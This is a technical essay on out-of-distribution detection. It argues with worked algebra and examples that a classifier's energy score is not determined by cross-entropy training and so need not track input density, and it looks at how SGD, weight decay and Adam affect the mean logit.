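# Why cross-entropy training does not make a classifier's energy score a density

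## The energy score and the claim that it measures input density

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. It returns an answer even for inputs that belong to none of those classes, so engineers often pair it with a second number meant to show whether the input resembles the training data. The energy score is widely used for this because it can be computed from the classifier's existing outputs, without retraining or a second model. Many papers also describe it as an estimate, up to a constant, of how probable the input is. That is a much stronger claim than saying the score is a useful filter, since a score can filter inputs well without estimating their probability.

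### From logits to an energy

Take a classifier with K classes. All of its layers except the last turn an input x into a list of numbers, the feature vector h(x), whose Euclidean length is the feature norm. The last linear layer then computes one number per class: it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a bias for that class, so that f_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k. The K numbers f_1(x), ..., f_K(x) are the logits, and they can take any real value. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities,

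p_k = exp(f_k) / sum_j exp(f_j),

which are all positive and sum to 1. Training adjusts the weights of every layer to lower the cross-entropy, which for one labelled example is minus the natural log of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct class.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and an image has the feature vector (2, 1). With weights (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (−1, 1) for horse, and no biases, the logits are 2, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add to 10.48. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. If the image shows a cat, the cross-entropy is −log 0.705, or about 0.35.

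The softmax uses the total of 10.48 only as a divisor. The energy keeps it:

E(x) = −log sum_k exp f_k(x).

For the cat image, the energy is E(x) = −log 10.48 = −2.35. The energy score is its negative, S(x) = −E(x) = 2.35. Because exponentials grow so fast, the largest logit dominates the sum, and S(x) always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K (here between 2 and 3.10). The cross-entropy equals S(x) minus the logit of the correct class, which here is 2.35 − 2 = 0.35.

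The sign of the energy score causes confusion in this literature. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the score as a detector for any trained classifier. They call E(x) itself the "energy score", but they compare −E(x) with a threshold and reject inputs that fall below it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the same formula with the same minus sign but says that unfamiliar inputs usually get a lower free energy (the physicists' name for E), which is the reverse of Liu and colleagues' rule. With S(x) defined as −E(x), a high score, and so a low energy, is read as a sign of a familiar input. Liu and colleagues also include a temperature T that divides the logits, but larger values made their detector worse, so they recommend T = 1, which gives the formula above.

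### Which class, and how probable an input

The softmax probabilities estimate p(y|x), the probability of class y given that the input is x. The input density p(x) is a different quantity: how probable the input itself is under the distribution that produced the training data. (For continuous inputs it is a density rather than a probability, so it can exceed 1.)

The class probability p(y|x) can be high even where the input density p(x) is tiny. Let each input be a single number, and let two equally common classes follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, one centred on −1 and the other on +1. At x = 1, the correct probability for the right-hand class is 0.88 and the input density is 0.23. At x = 10, far beyond anything either class would plausibly produce, the correct probability for the right-hand class exceeds 0.99999999, while the density is about 5 × 10^−19. A classifier that outputs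 this probability is correct, because if one of the two classes produced the number 10, it was almost certainly the right-hand one. But a user would also want to know that the input is extremely unusual, and p(y|x) does not provide that information.

This is why the input density p(x) is useful to the designer of a system that should abstain on unfamiliar inputs, or answer "I don't know" in Valdenegro-Toro's phrase. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) call it a fundamental dilemma that the ideal detector would threshold this density, but a classifier learns p(y|x) and does not explicitly estimate p(x).

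An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source other than the training distribution, for example an image of a class the classifier never trained on. This definition depends on the input's source and not on any score, so researchers can use it to test a score. They take a classifier trained on, say, CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. They then compute the score for held-out CIFAR-10 images and for images from another collection, often SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers. The test is harder with CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of similar photographs. Its images are "near" OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because they resemble the training data more closely than "far" OOD images, such as handwritten digits, do.

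Two figures summarise how well a score separates the collections. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn familiar input scores higher than a randomly drawn unfamiliar one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that score above a threshold chosen to accept 95% of the familiar inputs, so lower is better. If 95 of 100 CIFAR-10 images and 30 of 100 house-number images score above 5, FPR95 is 30%. Both figures depend only on how the score ranks the inputs.

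Densities that models learn from images have a poor record by these measures. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) report an AUROC of 0.05 for Glow, a generative model that computes an explicit density for each image, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and SVHN as the unfamiliar one. Glow therefore gave the SVHN house number a higher density than the CIFAR-10 image in about 95% of pairs. So estimating p(x) is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting unfamiliar images well.

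### Reading logits as a joint density

The link between a classifier's energy and input density comes from the same work by Grathwohl and colleagues. They start from energy-based models, which represent a density as exp(−E(x)) divided by a normalising constant. As they point out, any function that takes x and returns a single number can serve as E. Their observation was that a classifier already supplies such a function. They read each logit as the log of an unnormalised joint density of input and class,

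p_θ(x, y) = exp f_y(x) / Z,

where θ stands for the network's weights and Z is the total of exp f_k(x) over all classes, integrated over all possible inputs. Z makes the whole thing sum to 1. It is finite for images, whose pixel values have a limited range, but nobody can compute it in practice, because the integral runs over every possible image.

Summing over the classes removes y and leaves a density for the input alone:

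p_θ(x) = sum_k exp f_k(x) / Z, and so log p_θ(x) = S(x) − log Z.

Dividing the joint density by this marginal density cancels Z and returns the ordinary softmax, so the interpretation is consistent with the classifier's existing predictions. It also treats the softmax denominator as an unnormalized density of the input, which makes the energy score a log density up to an unknown additive constant.

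A detector works equally well without the missing constant. Z depends on the weights but not on the input, so when one classifier scores two inputs, the difference in log p_θ equals the difference in S. Ranking inputs by energy score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by p_θ(x), and the same AUROC and FPR95. The energy score doesn't give the absolute level of log p_θ, but engineers don't need it because they set the threshold from the scores of familiar inputs.

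The subscript matters because it distinguishes p_θ(x), the density that the logits define, from p(x), the density of the data. Even a network with random weights has a p_θ(x). The algebra above shows that S(x) is the log of p_θ(x) up to a constant, but it does not show that p_θ(x) resembles p(x). Grathwohl and colleagues added a second training objective to fit p_θ(x) to the data. They described their method as making use of an "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits", which ordinary classifier training does not constrain.

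### The claim for ordinary classifiers

Liu and colleagues used the same energy without the extra training. They presented this as an advantage because fitting a density over images is unstable and slow, whereas their score comes from a "purely discriminative" classifier, which has learned only to tell classes apart. But they still interpreted the score in terms of density. In the abstract, they describe energy scores as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs", and in the conclusion they make the stronger claim that the scores are "provably aligned" with it.

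The proof is hard to find in the paper. The background section says that energies can be turned into a density p(x) through the Gibbs distribution, but the equation that follows is for p(y|x), and its denominator sums over classes, not inputs. The paper also argues that cross-entropy training pushes energy down on the training data, but that is a claim about how gradients behave, not a proof about densities.

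"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives two reasons for using the energy score that are in some tension. It notes that the densities learned by deep generative models are unreliable for detection, but it then recommends the energy because it aligns with density. Both reasons can hold if the fault lies with the generative models rather than with density itself. In that case, though, the classifier would have to estimate density better than the generative models do, even though it was never trained to estimate density.

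Their best-known illustration compares a CIFAR-10 image with an SVHN image, using a WideResNet (a standard image network) trained on CIFAR-10. The maximum softmax probability, the usual confidence score, was 1.0 for the first and 0.99 for the second, so a confidence threshold could hardly separate them. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, giving scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

Liu and colleagues derive an identity that explains the gap. The log of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus S(x). For the house number, log 0.99 is about −0.01, so the largest logit must be about 7.1. For the CIFAR-10 image, it must be about 11.2. Almost all of the difference between the scores is therefore a difference in the largest logit. Liu and colleagues see the subtraction as the flaw in softmax confidence, because the largest logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for familiar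 inputs, and subtracting one from the other cancels the useful signal.

The example is fair but limited evidence that the energy score can separate two inputs when confidence cannot, and it provides little evidence about density. If the scores were log densities, the density at the CIFAR-10 image would be e^4.08, or about 59, times the density at the house number. The true ratio is unknown, and the example doesn't show whether 59 is close to it.

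Papers still routinely begin by interpreting the energy score as a measure of input density. In *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) derive −log p(x) as an energy plus log Z and correctly note that leaving out Z "does not affect OOD detection". They then insert the logits of a fixed, already trained classifier and treat the resulting energy as a surrogate for −log p(x). They explain why Z can be omitted but do not justify this more doubtful substitution. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives only the energy formula, which contains just logits and a temperature, and says the equation shows that the score is "directly related to the probability of the input sample".

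Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) give the most formal recent version of the claim in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*. They work on conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of classes guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. They use the energy of ordinary pretrained classifiers to make the sets larger for difficult inputs. In their first proposition, they state that the energy is a valid measure of the model's uncertainty because it grows in proportion to minus the log of the "model-implied data density". Apart from the constant log Z, this is true by definition, since they have just defined the model-implied density as exp(−E(x))/Z (at temperature 1). The same proposition would hold for the random network. In the sentence before the proposition, they make the substantive claim that inputs from high-density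 regions of the *data* distribution receive low energy, and they cite Liu and colleagues for it.

They repeat the two-image demonstration with a ResNet-56 and two images from CIFAR-100. Softmax confidence was 1.0 and 0.998, and the energy scores were 32.49 and 14.08. This time both images come from the dataset the network was trained on, but the second is hard to classify. The network gets it wrong and ranks the correct class 27th. If the scores were log densities at temperature 1, the hard image would be about a hundred million times less probable than the easy one. That is conceivable, but a more modest explanation is that the score fell because the image was difficult for the network to classify. Akhavan Attar and colleagues use the score to measure this difficulty, which does not require the score to be a density.

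Burapacheep and Li (Li co-wrote the 2020 paper with Liu) now say that the energy score of an ordinary classifier "does not necessarily reflect the log-likelihood". Marín (2026), in *ZeroPoint*, goes further and argues that a threshold on energy rests on "a quantity the model never learns", because adding the same amount to every logit of an input changes its energy but not the loss. If they are right, the problem lies in the training objective, not in the unknown Z or in networks that are too small or badly trained. Cross-entropy trains a network to get p(y|x) right, but the density reading also needs S(x) to follow log p(x).

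## The proof that identical predictions allow any energy

Marín's objection takes only a few lines of algebra to prove. Choose any function g(x) that returns one number for each input, and add that number to all K logits of the input. This per-input constant must be the same for every class, but it can differ from one input to the next. The probability of class k becomes

exp(f_k(x) + g(x)) / sum_j exp(f_j(x) + g(x)) = [exp g(x) · exp f_k(x)] / [exp g(x) · sum_j exp f_j(x)] = p_k.

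The factor exp g(x) multiplies every term above and below the line, so it cancels. Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the probability of the correct class, so the loss on every example stays the same too. In the energy score there is no numerator to cancel the factor:

log sum_k exp(f_k(x) + g(x)) = S(x) + g(x).

The cat image from earlier had logits of 2, 1 and −1. Adding 10 to each gives 12, 11 and 9. The probabilities are still 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 and the loss is still 0.35, but the score rises from 2.35 to 12.35. The same kind of shift can reverse the ranking in the best-known demonstration of the score, in which a CIFAR-10 photograph scored 11.19 and a house number scored 7.11. Suppose another network gave the photograph the same logits but gave the house number logits that were all 5 higher. Its predictions and confidence would be the same for both images, but the house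 number would score 12.11 and appear more familiar than the photograph.

Because the loss is the same at every input, its gradient with respect to the input, which lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes, is also the same. But Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the gradient of a single logit changes, because it gains the gradient of g. Researchers often draw this logit gradient as a map of the pixels that influenced a classifier's prediction. Since g is arbitrary, two networks with identical predictions can produce completely different maps. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

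Programmers rely on the same identity whenever they train a classifier, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains in its account of numerically stable cross-entropy. Exponentials of large logits overflow, so the code subtracts a number (usually the largest logit) from all the logits, takes the log of the sum of exponentials, and adds the number back. Computing only the class probabilities would not require the last step.

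### Any density at all

Because g(x) can be any function, it is possible to choose the score first and then work out the g that produces it. Let q(x) be any function that is positive at every input, and set

g(x) = log q(x) − S(x).

The new score is S(x) + log q(x) − S(x), which equals log q(x) at every input. Each new logit is log p_k + log q(x), because f_k(x) − S(x) is the log of the class probability p_k.

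If q(x) is the true input density p(x), a CIFAR-10 classifier's energy score is exactly the log density. If q(x) is 1/p(x) instead, the score ranks inputs with positive p(x) in reverse order, with the rarest at the top. With q(x) = 1, every input scores zero and the detector does no better than chance. Using a density fitted to house numbers would give images of house numbers the highest scores, even though the classifier is for CIFAR-10. All of these classifiers have the same accuracy and loss, and they give any particular image the same confidence.

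The standard argument for preferring energy to softmax confidence already uses one such shift. Subtracting the largest logit from all of an input's logits turns its energy E into the log of its softmax confidence, which supposedly spoils the energy's alignment with p(x). *ETran* (2023), which uses energy to predict how well a pretrained network will transfer to a new task, and *Energy-based Domain-Adaptive Segmentation with Depth Guidance* (2024) both repeat this argument from the 2020 energy paper, and *ETran* treats the alignment as proved.

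But a network whose largest logit is already zero at every input is just as good a classifier as the original. Its energy score S(x) is minus the log of its confidence, so its scores are highest for the inputs it is least sure about. The argument is correct that a per-input shift can destroy a link between the score and density, but it depends on that link existing before the shift, which the loss gives no reason to expect.

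### What cross-entropy does determine

More data does not help. Suppose that a classifier has trained on unlimited data and has reached the lowest possible expected loss. Its softmax outputs then equal the true p(y|x) wherever the training distribution produces inputs. Adding g(x) leaves the loss on each example alone, so it leaves the average alone as well, and the shifted classifier is also optimal. The best logits therefore form a whole family,

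f_k(x) = log p(k|x) + c(x),

with c(x) free. (If a class has a true probability of exactly zero, its logit would have to be minus infinity, and training can only approach the optimum. The freedom in c(x) remains.)

A training objective identifies a quantity if all models that reach the optimum agree on it. Cross-entropy identifies the differences between the logits of one input, because c(x) drops out of them:

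f_k(x) − f_j(x) = log [p(k|x) / p(j|x)].

Differences between logits are log-ratios of class probabilities. In the cat example, the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 1, so the network assigns cat e (about 2.72) times the probability of dog. K logits have only K − 1 independent differences, so the loss leaves one number per input undetermined. The mean logit conveniently measures this number, since adding g(x) to every logit raises the mean by g(x).

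Minimizing the expected loss also determines the maximum softmax probability, which depends only on the differences between logits. It doesn't determine the energy score or the gap in energy score between two inputs. The gap matters more, because a detector that compares scores with a threshold needs only the gaps. All of this concerns inputs that the training distribution can produce. The expected loss has no terms for other inputs, so it doesn't determine even their class probabilities.

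Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, made the underlying point about likelihoods well before anyone was thresholding the energies of deep networks. Training only on p(y|x), Minka argued, amounts to fitting a joint model of the form

p(y|x, θ) · p(x|θ′),

in which the inputs have their own parameters θ′, independent of θ. The log-likelihood of the data splits into a sum of two terms, one containing only θ and the other only θ′. The best θ therefore doesn't depend on θ′, and cross-entropy training maximises the θ term while ignoring the other. If someone wants a density for the inputs, they have to fit θ′. Reading a density off the energy means using θ for that job instead, although only the labels given the inputs played a part in choosing it. Minka does allow for a link between the two parameter sets: one can force them to be equal and fit the joint likelihood,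 which is ordinary generative training, or couple them more loosely through a prior. Either way the modeller has to add the link to the objective.

Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023) write in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* that p(x) "is not being optimized at all" in standard classifier training.

### Two bell curves and two energies

The smallest worked example comes from Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*. They consider several equally common classes, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of the same spread. They plot a version with single-number inputs and two classes, centred on +2 and −2, each with variance 1.

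The log density of a bell curve is a downward parabola plus a constant. The natural logits for this problem are therefore quadratic:

−(x − 2)²/2 for the right-hand class and −(x + 2)²/2 for the left-hand class.

Their difference is 4x, so the softmax gives the right-hand class a probability of sigmoid(4x), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). This is the correct posterior. Now expand the squares. The logits become −x²/2 + 2x − 2 and −x²/2 − 2x − 2, and the term −x²/2 is the same in both. It is a per-input constant, so the softmax cancels it. Dropping it leaves two linear logits,

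2x − 2 and −2x − 2,

whose difference is again 4x. In energy terms, g(x) = x²/2. The dropped term was what made both logits fall as x moved away from the data.

| x | Probability of right-hand class | log p(x) | Score, quadratic logits | Score, linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −2.92 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | −1.61 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.9999999 | −3.61 | −2.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 | above 0.9999999 | −33.61 | −32.00 | 18.00 |

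The quadratic score exceeds the log density by the constant log Z, which is 1.61, in every row. The linear score equals the quadratic score at x = 0 and rises without limit in both directions. At x = 10, where the density is about 3 × 10^−15, the linear score is higher than at the centre of either class.

Both classifiers are optimal and give the same p(y|x) for every x, but their energy scores make very different detectors. When each threshold is set to accept 95% of the training distribution, the quadratic score accepts inputs between about −3.6 and 3.6 and rejects the rest. The linear score rejects only inputs within about 0.43 of zero, where the two classes meet, so it accepts 10, 100 and a million. If the unfamiliar inputs all lie more than 4 from zero, FPR95 is 0% for the quadratic score and 100% for the linear score.

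Morteza and Li observe that a single-layer network computes linear logits, with the class means as its weights. This makes the solution whose energy is unrelated to density the more ordinary of the two. A deep network's score need not also grow as an image moves away from the training data, because its last layer is linear in the features rather than the pixels, and the features of an unfamiliar image may well be small. The example proves that a perfect classifier can have an energy unrelated to density, but it doesn't show how often trained networks do.

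Their remedy is to estimate a mean for each class and a shared covariance, then compute the energy from the quadratic logits. They prove that this energy follows the log density, but the proof assumes that the data are Gaussian with a shared covariance. With a deep network, they make this assumption about the feature vectors, so the density is of features rather than of images.

### Who raised the objection

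Grathwohl and colleagues, who introduced the density interpretation, mention the shift right after defining p_θ(x). They saw it as an opportunity because their second training objective could use the spare degree of freedom. Other researchers kept the formula but dropped that objective, which left the density claim without support.

In 2020, Srinivas and Fleuret drew the sceptical conclusion about explanations rather than detectors. A common test of a pixel map deletes the pixels that the map rates as unimportant and checks how much the output changes. They recommend measuring the change in class probabilities or accuracy, because the change in a logit includes any change in the per-input constant. They also asked why the gradient maps of ordinary networks look so orderly when they could be arbitrary. They conjectured that standard training may, by accident, bring the density implied by the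 logits closer to the true one, and tested this by training networks to increase or reduce the match. The shift proof can't refute this conjecture, because it shows only that the loss doesn't guarantee a match.

The objection seems to have played no part in the review of the 2020 energy paper by Liu and colleagues. It does not appear in the published conference reviews, and one of the four reviewers wrote that the claims were all "correct and substantiated". Another asked Liu and colleagues to make their key observation more formal or to check it in a synthetic experiment. The two-Gaussian example, published a year later, is about as simple as such an experiment could be. A third reviewer noticed that Grathwohl and colleagues had already tested the same quantity, up to a constant, with much worse detection results, and asked why. The difference is puzzling if both networks' energies estimate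 log p(x), but much less so if an ordinary classifier's energy can be something else.

The fourth reviewer came closest, writing that the scores would need to be "self-normalized" and suggesting log scores in place of logits. If that means the logs of the class probabilities, the change removes the per-input constant and the signal with it. The exponentials of the log probabilities add to 1 for every input, so every input gets an energy score of zero.

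Yixuan Li co-wrote the 2020 paper, the 2021 counterexample and the formal statement that followed. In an appendix, Burapacheep and Li give a theorem titled "Misalignment between energy score and likelihood". They start from p_θ(y|x) = p_θ(x, y) / p_θ(x) and multiply the numerator and denominator by a positive function φ(x). The ratio is unchanged, but the energy, which is minus the log of the denominator, becomes −log [p_θ(x) φ(x)]. This is the shift proof with g(x) = log φ(x). The theorem states only that the energy does not *necessarily* reflect −log p(x), and the argument supports nothing stronger because φ(x) = 1 is allowed. In the main text, they attribute the problem to logits that can be "unconstrained" and propose a different score for networks that they train with feature vectors of fixed length.

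*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) treats the shift as a practical fault in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. It calls the effect "logit shift" and proves that a shift can make the energy score arbitrarily high or low without changing the probability of the predicted class. The detector it sets out to improve averages each node's score with those of its neighbours, so one extreme score distorts the scores around it. The fix includes a training penalty on how much the sum of the logits varies between nodes. That sum is K times the mean logit, so the penalty acts directly on the mean, which cross-entropy leaves free. The penalty makes the mean logit more even across nodes but does not fit it to a density.

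### Z, temperature and class offsets

It is easy to confuse g(x) with the normalising constant Z, which is a single number for the whole network. Adding the same amount c to the logits of every input raises both S(x) and log Z by c, so p_θ(x) and every ranking stay the same. Adding a g(x) that varies between inputs changes the shape of p_θ(x), and no value of Z can undo that. Sustek and colleagues note that a classifier's logits match those of a joint density model only if the free factor exp g(x) does not depend on x, because Z is the same for every input and every class. The usual remark that a detector can ignore the unknown constant therefore applies to Z but not to g(x).

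Temperature scaling divides the logits by T. With T = 2, the logits of the cat image become 1, 0.5 and −0.5, the probability of cat falls from 0.705 to about 0.55, and the cross-entropy rises from 0.35 to 0.60. The scale of the logits therefore affects the loss, but adding the same amount to every logit does not. No choice of temperature removes the shift, because the energy score at temperature T is T · log sum_k exp(f_k(x)/T), and adding g(x) to every logit still adds exactly g(x) to the score.

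The bias of whole classes is a more recent source of confusion. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes get larger logits than others on familiar data, even when the input contains no stronger evidence for them. Its detector subtracts each class's average logit, measured on familiar inputs, before computing the energy. These offsets differ between classes and are the same for every input, unlike g(x), which shifts every class's logit equally and can vary with the input. Removing the offsets generally changes the class probabilities, so the loss depends on them. The subtraction also barely constrains g(x). If all the logits shift by g(x), the class averages all shift by the average of g, and the corrected energy score still moves by g(x) minus that average.

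### Networks that cannot realise every shift

A defender of the density reading might object that the strong form allows any function g(x), while a real network has a fixed architecture and a limited number of weights. The algebra permits adding the log density of house numbers to the logits, but a real network may be unable to compute that shift. Perhaps the shifts it can compute are harmless.

Changing only the last layer can shift a classifier's energy in many ways without changing its predictions. Adding the same vector v to the weights of every class, and the same number c to every bias, raises each logit by v · h(x) + c, where h(x) is the feature vector. The class probabilities stay the same for all inputs, and so do the layers that compute the features. A network with 512 features can therefore realise a family of shifts with 513 adjustable numbers, without any extra capacity.

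This is enough to reverse the ranking of two images. In the cat network, the weights were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and the image with features (2, 1) scored 2.35. A second image with features (4, 2) would score 4.13, making it look more familiar than the first. Subtracting 3 from the first weight of every class changes the scores to −3.65 and −7.87, so the second image now looks less familiar, but the network's predictions for both images stay the same. The earlier layers can add to this freedom by learning new features for v to act on.

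Even when the architecture limits which energies are possible, the remaining options may not include the density. In the two-Gaussian example, a classifier with linear logits can add any linear function of x to both logits without changing its predictions, so infinitely many energies remain possible. None of them matches the log density, because that would require adding −x²/2, which is not linear. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) warns of a related problem with mixture models, which describe the features of each class with its own density. A single mixture model might not maximise the likelihood of the labels and the likelihood of the features at the same time, so the paper's method keeps the softmax for telling classes apart and fits a separate density to the features.

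A designer could build an architecture that left the density as the only choice, but would have to supply the form of the density in advance, as Morteza and Li do by assuming Gaussian classes. Cross-entropy has the same value for every shift that a given network can realise, so any preference among them has to come from elsewhere, such as the initial weights, the path that gradient descent takes from them, or a penalty that the engineer adds to the loss.

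## What gradient training does with the free constant

Cross-entropy is the same for every choice of the function c(x) in the optimal logits, but each training run ends with a particular one. For the last layer, we can mostly determine which one with a few lines of algebra.

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class k is

p_k − y_k,

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Gradient descent therefore raises the correct logit and lowers each of the others in proportion to its probability. Both the p_k and the y_k sum to 1, so the K gradients sum to zero.

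The gradients for the class weight vectors also sum to zero. Since logit k is w_k · h(x) + b_k, the gradient for the weight vector w_k is (p_k − y_k) h(x), and the factors p_k − y_k sum to zero over the K classes. A step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, so it leaves the sum of the weight vectors and the sum of the biases unchanged.

In the cat network, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) add up to (0, 2). After one step on the cat image at a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.059 for cat and falls by 0.052 for dog and 0.007 for horse, so the first weights of the three classes still add up to 0.

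Dividing the two sums by K gives an average weight vector w̄ and an average bias b̄, and the mean logit of an input is w̄ · h(x) + b̄. SGD keeps w̄ and b̄ at their initial values for any data, batch size or learning rate. Momentum, which adds past gradients to the current one, doesn't change this because the past gradients also sum to zero over the classes. The mean logit can still change because the earlier layers keep changing h(x). But the gradient that reaches the features is the sum of (p_k − y_k) w_k, and adding the same vector to every w_k does not change it. The loss therefore does not train the earlier layers to align the features with w̄.

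Most training recipes for image classifiers also use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. The loss gradient restores the differences between the class weights but not their sum, so the sum shrinks towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, the sum is multiplied by 0.99995 at each step, and about 14% of it remains after 40,000 steps. Lowering the learning rate during training slows the decay.

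In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived this as one of several conservation laws that follow from changes to the weights that leave the loss unchanged. They tested it by training VGG-16, an image network, on Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs and tracking the sum of each feature's weights over all classes. The sums decayed exponentially, almost exactly as predicted, and fell faster with stronger weight decay. With a very high momentum of 0.99, the sums oscillated as they fell, which the theory also predicts. The experiment didn't measure mean logits, but once the sums are near zero, the mean logit can be little more than the average bias, which is the same for every input.

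The sum also tends to start small. A common default draws each weight uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of features. With 10 classes and 512 features, a feature vector of length 10 then has a mean logit of roughly ±0.08, even before weight decay. This estimate assumes the features and w̄ are unrelated, but it is much smaller than the gap of 4.08 between the CIFAR-10 photograph and the house number. In the two-Gaussian example, the linear logits also have a constant mean (−2), whereas the quadratic logits that follow the density have a mean that varies with x.

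### Adam moves the average

The exact law fails for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients, so weights with small gradients get relatively large steps. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step in the cat network would raise both cat weights by 0.1 and lower all four dog and horse weights by 0.1. The sum of the three classes' weight vectors would change from (0, 2) to (−0.1, 1.9), and the cat image's mean logit would drop from 0.67 to 0.57.

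*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) proves that, in language models, SGD preserves the average class weight vector and Adam in general does not. The classes are the roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, and each token's class weight vector is its output embedding. Adam's running average of squared gradients for a token turned out to be roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Adam therefore magnifies the updates of rare tokens, and the updates no longer sum to zero.

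They trained models with 125 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, changing only the optimiser for the embeddings. With Adam, the average embedding ended with a length of 2.14, or 82% of the typical length of a single embedding. It was 1.10 after training on 5 billion tokens, so longer training increased the drift. The length was 0.11 with Coupled Adam, their variant that uses the same divisor for every token, and 0.01 with SGD and momentum. The SGD figure need not be exactly zero, because these models also used the embeddings for their input, and the gradients from that use do not have to cancel.

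*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) reports the mean logits of models with 16 to 221 million parameters, trained at seven learning rates. At the higher rates, the mean logit of the unmodified models diverged. Subtracting the average embedding from every embedding after each step kept the mean logit at zero. At rates where ordinary training converged, this subtraction left the spread of the logits essentially unchanged, as expected from the shift proof.

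Drift matters to a detector only if it differs between inputs. The shift is w̄ · h(x), so the mean logit can vary more with the features when w̄ is longer. The effect is probably weaker in image datasets with equally common classes, where the squared gradients should differ less from class to class, but none of these experiments covers that case.

### The part of the score that the softmax fixes

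The mean logit is only one part of the energy score. Each log-probability is log p_k = f_k − S(x), and averaging this over the K classes gives

S(x) = mean logit − (1/K) sum_k log p_k.

The second term is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the uniform distribution u, which gives each class a probability of 1/K,

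KL(u || p) = sum_k (1/K) log [(1/K) / p_k] = −log K − (1/K) sum_k log p_k.

Substituting this into the first equation gives

S(x) = mean logit + log K + KL(u || p).

The KL term is zero when all classes are equally probable and positive otherwise. For the cat image, the three parts are 0.67, 1.10 and 0.58, which add up to 2.35, as before. The shift changes only the first part, because the second is the same for every input and the third depends only on the class probabilities.

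When the mean logit is near zero, the score is close to the average of −log p_k over all classes, which depends only on the softmax probabilities. This average is also the network's expected cross-entropy if the input is labelled uniformly at random. A high score means the network has given most of the wrong classes extremely small probabilities.

The average counts every class equally, so very small probabilities can change it a lot. The predictions (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.98, 0.0199, 0.0001) have the same maximum softmax probability. Their entropies are also close, at 0.112 and 0.099, because entropy weights each class by its own probability. With a mean logit of zero, however, their energy scores are 3.08 and 4.38. The increase comes from the third class, whose probability fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. A further fall to 0.000001 would add about 1.5 to the score, although the prediction would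 barely change.

The softmax discards only the mean logit. If that mean is the same for all inputs, the full list of probabilities is enough to recover every difference in energy between them, and if it hardly varies, little information is lost. Liu and colleagues write that working with the original logits "yields more useful information" than the softmax score. That is true because the softmax score keeps only the largest probability, but the logits need not be more informative than the full list of probabilities.

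The paper's example shows how much the largest probability can leave out. Researchers usually train WideResNets with SGD and weight decay, so suppose that the mean logits of both images were about zero. The scores of 11.19 and 7.11 then imply that the nine losing classes had a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 4 in a million for the CIFAR-10 photograph and about 370 in a million for the house number. This 93-fold difference is entirely present in the softmax output.

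SGD with weight decay pushes the free constant towards a value that does not vary with the input. The shift proof had left open the possibility that training would instead set the constant at each input to whatever made S(x) a log density. Suppose a classifier reaches the lowest possible expected loss and has a mean logit of zero everywhere. Its score at x is then the average of −log p(k|x) over the classes, which depends only on the true class probabilities. Two inputs with the same class probabilities would get the same score even if one were a million times more common.

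Real image classifiers don't reach that optimum. Most photographs have one clearly correct label, so the ideal probability of the other classes is close to zero and the ideal score has no practical upper limit. Training stops at a finite score for each image, and the loss alone does not determine that score.

### Whether training lowers the energy of its own data

Liu and colleagues argue separately that familiar inputs should have low energy. They split the cross-entropy gradient into a part that lowers the energy −f_y of the correct class y and a part that raises the energies of the other classes. They then treat E(x) as a smooth approximation of −f_y, because they take the correct class to dominate the sum of exponentials. They conclude that training lowers E(x) on the training data overall.

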